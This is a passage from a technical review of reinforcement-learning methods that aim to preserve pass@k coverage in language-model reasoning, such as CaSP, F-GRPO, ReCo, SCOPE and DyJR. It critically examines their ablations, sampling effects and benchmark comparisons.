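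Because N = 1 is so close to the penalty alone, comparing the two also gives a rough measure of noise. Their averages differ by 0.8 points at 256 attempts, but the differences on single benchmarks are much bigger, with 83.7 against 75.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 55.1 against 64.9 percent on AIME 2025. These are gaps of two or three problems on each exam, in opposite directions. CaSP's lead over GRPO on AIME in the main results is about the same size.

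The ablations are too noisy to show which half matters more, or whether adding the second half helps. The best evidence for combining the halves is that N = 3 and N = 4 have the highest scores on the three largest benchmarks. The default solves 12 more problems than the penalty alone on those benchmarks, but CaSP's own count changed by as much between evaluations.

Stronger smoothing should help more if smoothing is what preserves the alternatives. Peng and colleagues write that pass@256 rises monotonically with α, but their scores don't show this:

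| α | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| Pass@256 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

The smallest α tested gives the highest score, and a tenfold increase lowers pass@1 by a point without raising pass@256. The ablation also treats GRPO as the case α = 0, but setting α to zero leaves the top-1 penalty in place, so the right comparison is the penalty-only run, at 79.9. The probability-weighted variant, which has little smoothing left, has the highest pass@256, though the margin could be noise.

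So the penalty may well account for most of the improvement, but it is tested less in the ablations than the other half of the method. None of them varies λ, so it is unknown whether the penalty would work better at 1.05 or 1.3.

The entropy gate has a clear effect:

| Positions affected | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.1 | 77.1 |
| 60% with the highest entropy | 38.6 | 76.9 |
| 40% | 41.6 | 79.3 |
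| 20% (default) | 43.4 | 80.5 |

Without the gate, pass@1 on AIME 2024 fell to 10.7 percent, below the base model's 13.2 percent. Both scores were highest with the narrowest gate tested, so an even narrower one might do better.

The default settings tie for the best pass@1 of all these runs, which were measured on the same benchmarks as the main results, so some of their advantage is likely due to selection. The average of the twelve gated versions, 42.9 / 79.8, is a more cautious estimate of the method's performance.

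### Logic and programming

For logic, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the easy part of SynLogic, a collection of generated puzzles with checkable answers. They tested it on held-out puzzles of the same kind and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the training data. In the 2025 version, the scores as pass@1 / pass@128 are:

| Training | SynLogic | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1 / 28.7 | 42.4 / 94.2 |
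| GRPO | 35.3 / 49.4 | 56.4 / 88.2 |
| Correct responses only | 27.3 / 43.6 | 54.9 / 82.8 |
| Incorrect responses only | 1.1 / 21.6 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 15.4 / 38.8 |
| SimKO | 34.7 / 55.0 | 58.4 / 92.0 |

SimKO outperforms the methods that rely on penalties on SynLogic. Although those methods match SimKO at 256 attempts in mathematics, they failed to learn the SynLogic task at all. When nearly every response is wrong, penalties give the model little information about what to do instead. SimKO avoids this problem because it keeps correct responses at full weight.

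On SynLogic, GRPO raised pass@128 by more than 20 points rather than lowering it, and SimKO added another 5.6. GRPO led SimKO by 0.6 points on pass@1. The 2026 version reports different logic scores for GRPO, which no longer leads on pass@1, so the pass@1 ranking is not strong evidence for either method.

On BBH, SimKO recovered nearly two thirds of the pass@128 that GRPO lost. This result is harder to interpret because many BBH tasks offer only a few possible answers. A model that guesses at random between two options will almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts. The incorrect-only model was right on 26.1 percent of single attempts but reached 93.5 percent pass@128. Some of the pass@128 that GRPO lost may therefore have come from lucky guesses.

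The programming tests in the 2026 version use LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+, with 16 responses per problem at temperature 0.7. That is enough to show whether CaSP improves results over a few attempts, but hardly enough to show whether it prevents the loss of coverage at large k. In mathematics, GRPO lost its lead over the base model only after 32 attempts on Qwen2.5-7B and after 128 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

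### The sampling puzzle

Smoothing gives the second and third candidates a minimum probability that is too low to affect the mathematics tests directly, because top-p sampling discards candidates at that level. The test settings would exclude them even at α = 0.1, which raises the minimum to 3.3 percent. The improvement in pass@256 must therefore come either from forks where the top-1 token's probability stays well below 1, or from wider exploration during training, which could let the model learn to solve more problems. Neither version of the paper separates these two effects.

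The comparison of temperatures offers some clues. In the table, the second column gives the top-1 probability above which a single rival is never drawn, assuming top-p stayed at 0.95. The other columns average pass@256 over the three largest benchmarks:

| Temperature | Cut-off for a single rival | Base | GRPO | CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
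| 0.6 | 0.85 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 83.1 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

CaSP's lead over GRPO is largest at temperature 0.2, at about 7 points, and levels off at about 3 points from 0.6 upward. At 0.2, attempts can differ only at forks where the top-1 token has a probability below about 0.64. If preserved alternatives explain the lead, they must therefore be close in probability to the top-1 token. The way the lead grows with the number of attempts also suggests this, because on Qwen2.5-Math-7B CaSP was already 3.4 points ahead of GRPO at four attempts, too few for rare branches to matter.

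In the two 20-token excerpts that Peng and colleagues examined, the CaSP-trained model takes more tokens to cover 95 percent of the probability at several positions than the GRPO-trained model does. Top-p sampling would have more than one token to choose from at those positions, at least at temperature 1.

Other results are consistent with CaSP exploring more widely during training. At temperature 0.2, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens, CaSP's average pass@1 was 44.1 percent and GRPO's was 42.0 percent. The solutions CaSP's model preferred were therefore better, and variety at test time does not explain that. One could check whether wider exploration does by comparing, over the course of training, the number of training problems on which each method found at least one correct response.

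The temperatures also matter for the comparison with the base model. On the three largest benchmarks, CaSP leads the base model by 10 points at temperature 0.2 and trails it by 2 at temperature 1. If each model uses its best temperature, the base model wins, 83.1 to 81.1. The six-benchmark average still favours CaSP, at 80.5 against 77.9, because of AIME. (One base-model entry for AIME 2024 appears to be a copying error. At temperature 0.8 it is identical to GRPO's entry at 1.0 and does not fit the average of its own row.)

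Peng and colleagues measured token probabilities and the number of problems solved, but did not count the different methods used in the solutions. *DyJR* includes such a count for other models, using a separate language model to sort 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by strategy. The base model used at least two strategies on 78 percent of the problems, and the GRPO-trained model on 12 percent. The same count for CaSP would show whether the alternatives it preserves are different methods or different wordings of the same method.

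### Comparisons by other groups

All the scores for SimKO and CaSP above come from the team that designed the method. Peng and colleagues have published their code, with training scripts for SimKO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so other groups can repeat the main experiment. Several closely related papers, including *Anchored Policy Optimization*, have not used SimKO as a baseline. *DyJR* uses SimKO's way of tracking probabilities by rank but does not run SimKO, and neither do Chen and colleagues in their study of overtraining.

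The GRPO baseline used to test CaSP does not seem weak, since other groups got similar results with GRPO. *F-GRPO* (2026) reports 37.2 / 72.0 for GRPO with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and Peng and colleagues report 38.4 / 72.3. On AIME 2025, Peng and colleagues' GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.5 / 52.1, slightly better than the 10.3 / 50.0 reported by Zhu and colleagues and the 10.8 / 46.7 reported by Chen and colleagues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports 9.2 / 46.7 for GRPO on the same benchmark, starting from a base model with nearly the same AIME 2024 scores. The four AIME 2025 results at 256 attempts differ by less than two problems.

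CaSP's scores can't be compared directly with another paper's, however, because the marking rules differ. Chen and colleagues also tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the answer. On Minerva, they measured 24.4 / 80.9 for the base model, while Peng and colleagues measured 16.5 / 68.8. The weights were the same, so the 12-point difference at 256 attempts, nearly three times CaSP's average gain over GRPO, comes from the evaluation.

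The marking rule could also change the comparison between base and trained models. A model trained with a verifier learns to present its answers in the expected form, while a base model may find the right answer but lose credit for putting it in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found that the looser rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark and also raised those of trained models, especially on Minerva. At temperature 0.6, CaSP and the base model score within a point of each other on each of the three largest benchmarks, so a different marking rule could put either one ahead.

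## Other ways to keep many-attempt success

SimKO and CaSP change how an update divides probability among the candidates at a position. Most other methods instead change how much each problem or response counts, which tokens a penalty protects, which candidates the model can choose from, or whether earlier responses stay in use.

### Giving hard problems more weight

GRPO scores each response separately, which favours pass@1. One alternative is to train for pass@k directly. If a model solves a problem at a rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is

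k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × (gradient of p)

For any one problem, the pass@k gradient therefore points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, but its size is multiplied by k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. This is because a correct response adds nothing to pass@k if another attempt has already succeeded. With k = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time, 0.06 at 50 percent, and less than one in a million at 90 percent.

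*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* puts several algorithms on a common scale. Each takes the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses and multiplies it by a function of the success rate. The table works out that function for three success rates, and its figures are comparable only down a column. *F-GRPO* gives less weight to easy problems by multiplying GRPO's advantages by a power of 1 − p, most often the square root:

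| Success rate | Plain reward | GRPO | F-GRPO | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.265 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.095 | 0.00000007 |

GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the model solves half the time, while training for pass@8 gives the most weight to those it solves about one time in nine. F-GRPO is a much milder change to GRPO than pass@8 training is.

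Reweighting problems in this way amounts to changing the reward. For example, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. Multiplying its advantages by 1 − p changes this objective to arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The square root term is largest at p = 0.5, so it acts as a regulariser that favours keeping some probability on responses currently marked wrong.

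*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns the pass@k gradient into a rule for scoring a group of responses. The rule considers every set of k responses from the group and credits a response wherever the best reward in the set would be lower without it. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct response gets credit only in sets where it is the sole correct one, and incorrect responses get none. With k = 8 and a group of 16, a lone correct response gets a credit of 0.5. If four responses are correct, each gets 0.06, and if ten or more are correct, none gets any.

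So only correct responses cause updates, as in the correct-only training that greatly reduced the variety of responses from Zhu and colleagues' model. But here the credit shrinks as successes become common, so training stops updating on problems the model usually solves. The rule takes almost no computation, but k cannot exceed the group size, so training for pass@256 would take at least 256 responses per problem.

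Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 responses per problem and compared their method with ordinary training and with an entropy bonus. The scores are pass@1 / pass@16 in percent, averaged over three runs. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract grid puzzles, of which they used an easy subset:

| Model and task | Ordinary (k = 1) | Entropy bonus | Trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.9 / 44.0 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
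| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.5 / 58.2 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.9 / 65.3 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.9 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 4.0 / 8.9 | 26.7 / 44.5 |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points on mathematics and programming but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. On the puzzles, it raised both, because ordinary training had stalled on problems the model almost never solved.

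The scores for different values of k probably come from separate evaluations. For Llama on programming under ordinary training, the second attempt adds 0.07 points and the next two add 1.77 in total. With a single set of samples, those two couldn't add more than twice what the second did. Small differences between neighbouring values of k therefore mean little, but the gains at 16 attempts are too large to come from differences between evaluations. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether the method preserved their coverage.

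### Groups that miss the rare solution

*F-GRPO* starts from sampling, not from the objective. Even a group mixed enough to produce an update can lack a particular rare solution. If the success rate is p and the rare solution has probability τ, the chance of an update that misses it is

(1 − τ)ᴳ − (p − τ)ᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

where G is the group size. Suppose that p is 0.5 and τ is 0.01. The chance is 49 percent with two responses, 92 percent with eight, 72 percent with 32 and 28 percent with 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. In between, training keeps reinforcing the common solutions, and the rare one can lose probability even while the model's total success rate rises.

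Training runs on Qwen2.5-7B followed roughly this pattern. Average pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks was 75.0 percent with groups of two responses, 64.1 percent with groups of eight and 70.1 percent with groups of 32. Average pass@1 rose with group size, from 36.2 to 37.3 to 39.2 percent. With groups of eight, F-GRPO reached 38.6 percent pass@1 and 70.3 percent pass@256, close to the results of GRPO with groups of 32. Across three models and three base algorithms, the method raised average pass@256 in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and never lowered average pass@1.

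In a maze experiment from the same paper, each maze had exactly one sequence of moves that counted as correct. Pass@k still fell during GRPO training, even though there were no alternative solutions to preserve, and F-GRPO reduced the drop. At least in mazes, then, some of the loss occurs because training on some problems hurts performance on others that rely on the same weights. Top-N smoothing within a correct response does not directly address this.

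### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Competition between problems also explains the lower pass@1 scores that Walder and Karkhanis report. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction on each problem, but not when averaged across problems, so following one can make the other objective worse.

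They give each problem an agreement score, the inner product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A negative score means that improving this problem tends to reduce accuracy overall. They then show that the inner product of the average pass@k and pass@1 gradients equals the average of

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × (agreement score)

For example, 80 percent of problems might be easy, with a success rate of 0.9 and an agreement score of +1, and the rest hard, with a success rate of 0.05 and a score of −2. The plain average score is +0.4. When the scores are weighted for k = 8, the easy problems contribute almost nothing and the average becomes −2.2. A small enough step along the pass@k gradient then raises pass@k and lowers pass@1, which Barakat and colleagues prove under standard smoothness assumptions. This conflict can't arise if no problem has a negative score.

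They first looked for the conflict in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, they selected 464 easy and 86 hard MATH problems, and the average agreement fell from +0.0028 to −0.0011 when they applied the pass@k weights. This selection leaves out all medium-difficulty problems, so it can't show how common the conflict is in an ordinary training set.

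The stronger test trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct five times with a pass@8 objective. Over 500 steps, pass@8 on MATH-500 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The cosine between the two gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25, as the theory predicts. These changes are relative to the starting model, not to a run trained for pass@1, so the training set-up could account for part of the drop in pass@1.

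The conflict between pass@1 and pass@k need not be permanent. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weights on hard problems, or checking their agreement scores before raising k.

### Giving common responses less weight

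*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) traces concentration to two features of GRPO. Likely responses appear more often in a group and so receive more of the gradient, and the ratio γ gives larger updates to tokens that have already become more likely.

As with single tokens, sampling some responses more often than others doesn't by itself concentrate probability. Dividing each response's update by its probability would still spread probability out, because it would push equally good responses toward being equally likely. ReCo uses a much weaker version, dividing by the group size times the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities so that long responses don't get enormous weights. A response with a mean of 0.80 then counts only 19 percent more than one with a mean of 0.95.

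ReCo also replaces γ with

p(1 − p) / [p_old(1 − p_old)]

where p and p_old are the sampled token's current and recorded probabilities. Park and colleagues describe this as giving larger updates to undecided positions. But the ratio is 1 for every token at the start of a round, whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.99, so it takes effect only as the probabilities move. Suppose reinforcement has raised a token from 0.80 to 0.88. GRPO would multiply its next update by 1.10, and ReCo by 0.66. If a penalty has lowered the same token to 0.72, GRPO multiplies the next update by 0.90 and ReCo by 1.26. Within a round, ReCo thus rewards likely tokens less and penalises them more, which is close in spirit to CaSP.

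Park and colleagues tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks. The scores are average pass@64 in percent:

| Model | Base | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

At small k, ReCo and GRPO perform about equally. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the response weights alone reached 68.1 and the new token ratio alone reached 67.7. ReCo also kept the openings of solutions varied. After training on the 7-billion-parameter model, 95 percent of the openings in a set of 16 responses were distinct, compared with 66 percent under GRPO. The measure compares the first 300 characters, so a change in wording alone counts as a new opening.

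With groups of eight, the response weight in the published formula shrinks the reward part of the objective to roughly a seventh of its former size, while the KL penalty for leaving the reference model keeps its coefficient. This may have the side effect of making the penalty about seven times as strong relative to the reward. A KL penalty can preserve coverage by itself, and testing the two parts of ReCo separately doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger penalty.

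### Choosing which tokens to protect

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy at each position to the objective, which rewards spreading probability whether or not the spread is useful. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.90, one sensible alternative has 0.05, and a thousand irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.05. A small step that raises entropy takes probability from the leading token and gives 45 percent of it to the irrelevant tokens, whereas top-N smoothing with N = 2 would give them none.

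Results for entropy bonuses vary. Walder and Karkhanis found that the bonus raised pass@16 by one to four points on mathematics and programming but lowered pass@1, even after they tuned its strength for each model and task. *DyJR* found no gain in average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base, where the bonus scored 29.7 percent and GRPO scored 29.8. It argues that an undirected bonus doesn't specifically preserve continuations that lead to correct answers.

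KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, is more selective. It applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance on which they blame the loss of entropy. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, keep the selective penalty but choose the tokens differently. Their method, SCOPE, gives each sampled token a redistribution score:

p(1 − p) × max(A, 0)

The product p(1 − p) reflects how much training moves a token's logit on average, and it is small for both rare and near-certain tokens. The score is zero for tokens in incorrect responses, because Jang and colleagues attribute the loss of entropy to reinforcement. SCOPE applies the penalty to the 5 percent of tokens with the highest scores.

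They compared ways of choosing that 5 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are accuracy in percent over 16 samples per problem:

| Tokens under the KL penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 71.5 | 12.5 |
| Random | 70.9 | 10.3 |
| Random forking tokens | 72.3 | 12.3 |
| Random forking tokens in correct responses | 74.7 | 16.0 |
| Highest covariance (KL-Cov) | 75.0 | 14.1 |
| Highest redistribution score (SCOPE) | 77.3 | 18.5 |

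Penalising randomly chosen forking tokens had little effect, but choosing them only from correct responses brought a clear gain. This fits the view that reinforcement causes much of the narrowing. SCOPE also beat GRPO in ten-seed comparisons. Its pass@k stayed above GRPO's up to 128 attempts, with a widening lead on AMC and AIME. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gained only 1.5 points on MATH-500 and none on AIME.

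A drawback of SCOPE's score is that it makes SCOPE more likely to restrain the reinforcement of correct responses on hard problems, where they are rare. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, whereas if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38. At the same token probability, the rare success therefore scores seven times higher. Pass@K Policy Optimization instead reinforces rare successes most. SCOPE's penalty may still protect other branches on hard problems, but whether its benefit comes from that protection can't be determined from its accuracy scores.

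### Restricting the candidates

Some researchers exclude unlikely tokens from training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the model sample only from its top-N candidates during training and compute the update over the same set, so all other tokens have probability zero in both steps. The first version of the paper argues that the long tail of irrelevant tokens adds noise to the gradient. The abstract of the ICML version instead emphasizes that many systems already sample from a truncated set but compute updates over the full vocabulary, and it attributes the gain to making the two match.

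To show that the restriction is safe, Pang and colleagues checked where the tokens of correct solutions rank. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, 99.2 percent of the tokens in reference solutions were among the model's 32 most likely tokens. In the model's own correct solutions, every token was in the top eight, but this result is partly circular because a model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. At the 99.2 percent rate for reference solutions, only about 20 percent of 200-token solutions would stay entirely within the top 32 if misses were independent.

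Pang and colleagues also observe that the tokens outside the candidate set appear mainly at the very start of an answer or are unusual symbols, and conclude that they hardly matter. But Zhou and Li found the largest losses on Countdown at the start of an answer, and Wei and colleagues found that trained models preferred openings that the base model had ranked low. A small candidate set could exclude such openings.

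Under the restriction, excluded tokens' logits get no gradient at that position, whereas ordinary GRPO lowers them slightly each time it reinforces another token. Within the set, training works as usual, so the most likely token can still crowd out the others. On tests in mathematics, programming and telecommunications, the method raised average accuracy from 36.2 to 37.9 percent with GRPO and from 36.4 to 37.3 percent with DAPO. Those scores average four samples per question, so they don't show how the method affects pass@k at large k.

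### Replaying recent successes

GRPO discards responses after each round, so a solution that stops appearing in new samples is no longer reinforced. Replay methods store correct responses and train on them again. Some reinforce the stored responses as if they were new, which can also concentrate probability on a few of them.

*DyJR* stores correct responses from the last eight training steps and uses them only to keep the model near its recent successes, not to reward them a second time. It admits more responses during the first 20 steps, when entropy falls fastest. For each token in a stored response, the method compares the current probability with the one recorded when the model wrote it. The penalty is lowest when the two are equal, so it pushes a token's probability back up if it has fallen and restrains it if it has risen. The upward push is strongest when the probability has dropped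 to about 30 percent of its recorded value, and fades as the probability nears zero.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 29.8 percent for GRPO, 31.8 and 32.6 percent for two methods that reinforce stored responses, and 34.1 percent for *DyJR*, with three runs per method. With the same rule for filling the buffer, *DyJR*'s anchor scored 34.1 percent and direct reinforcement scored 32.6 percent. Keeping responses for 64 steps instead of eight lowered *DyJR*'s score to 30.9 percent. With the eight-step limit, the buffer cannot help the model recover a solution it has not sampled for more than eight steps.

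### Costs, recovery and direct comparisons

The methods differ in what they need and in what they could bring back. The last column gives the change in first-attempt or average accuracy against the ordinary baseline in each method's own tests, so its entries don't rank the methods:

| Method | Extra cost | What it can support | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@K Policy Optimization (k = 8) | Almost none, but k is at most the group size | Rare successes that appear in the group | Down 2 to 4 points on mathematics and programming, up on ARC-AGI-1 |
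| F-GRPO | None | Rare successes, by limiting updates on easy problems | Level or up on mathematics |
| ReCo | Almost none | Less likely responses that appear in the group | About level |
| SCOPE | A reference model | Branches that the reference model still favours | Up |
| Promising tokens | Storage of the candidate sets | Nothing outside the set | Up 1 to 2 points |
| DyJR | Storage, and an eighth more responses in each update | Correct responses from the last eight steps | Up 4 points |

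Like top-N smoothing, SCOPE can support a branch that no response has taken, because its KL penalty covers the whole distribution at a position. Anchored Policy Optimization can also do this if the branch is in its frozen candidate set. Methods that reweight whole responses can support a branch only after the model samples it.

Few of these methods have met in the same experiment. Jang and colleagues ran SCOPE against KL-Cov, and Peng and colleagues ran CaSP against KL-Cov, an entropy-based method and one that trains for pass@k. Park and colleagues added ReCo to DAPO and to training on forking tokens only, and average pass@64 rose in both cases. (For forking tokens the printed gain is 1.8 points, but the five benchmark scores give 1.1.)

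The broadest comparison comes from *F-GRPO*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight and measured average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 |
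| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO has the best pass@1, while differential smoothing, another modification of GRPO, has the best pass@256. The most useful comparison may be with GRPO at a lower learning rate. The researchers reduced the rate just enough to match the average amount by which F-GRPO shrinks the advantages, and this alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained at 256 attempts. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so smaller updates don't explain the whole gain. But a method that simply changes the model less can appear to protect alternatives, and comparing it with plain GRPO at a single learning rate wouldn't reveal the difference.
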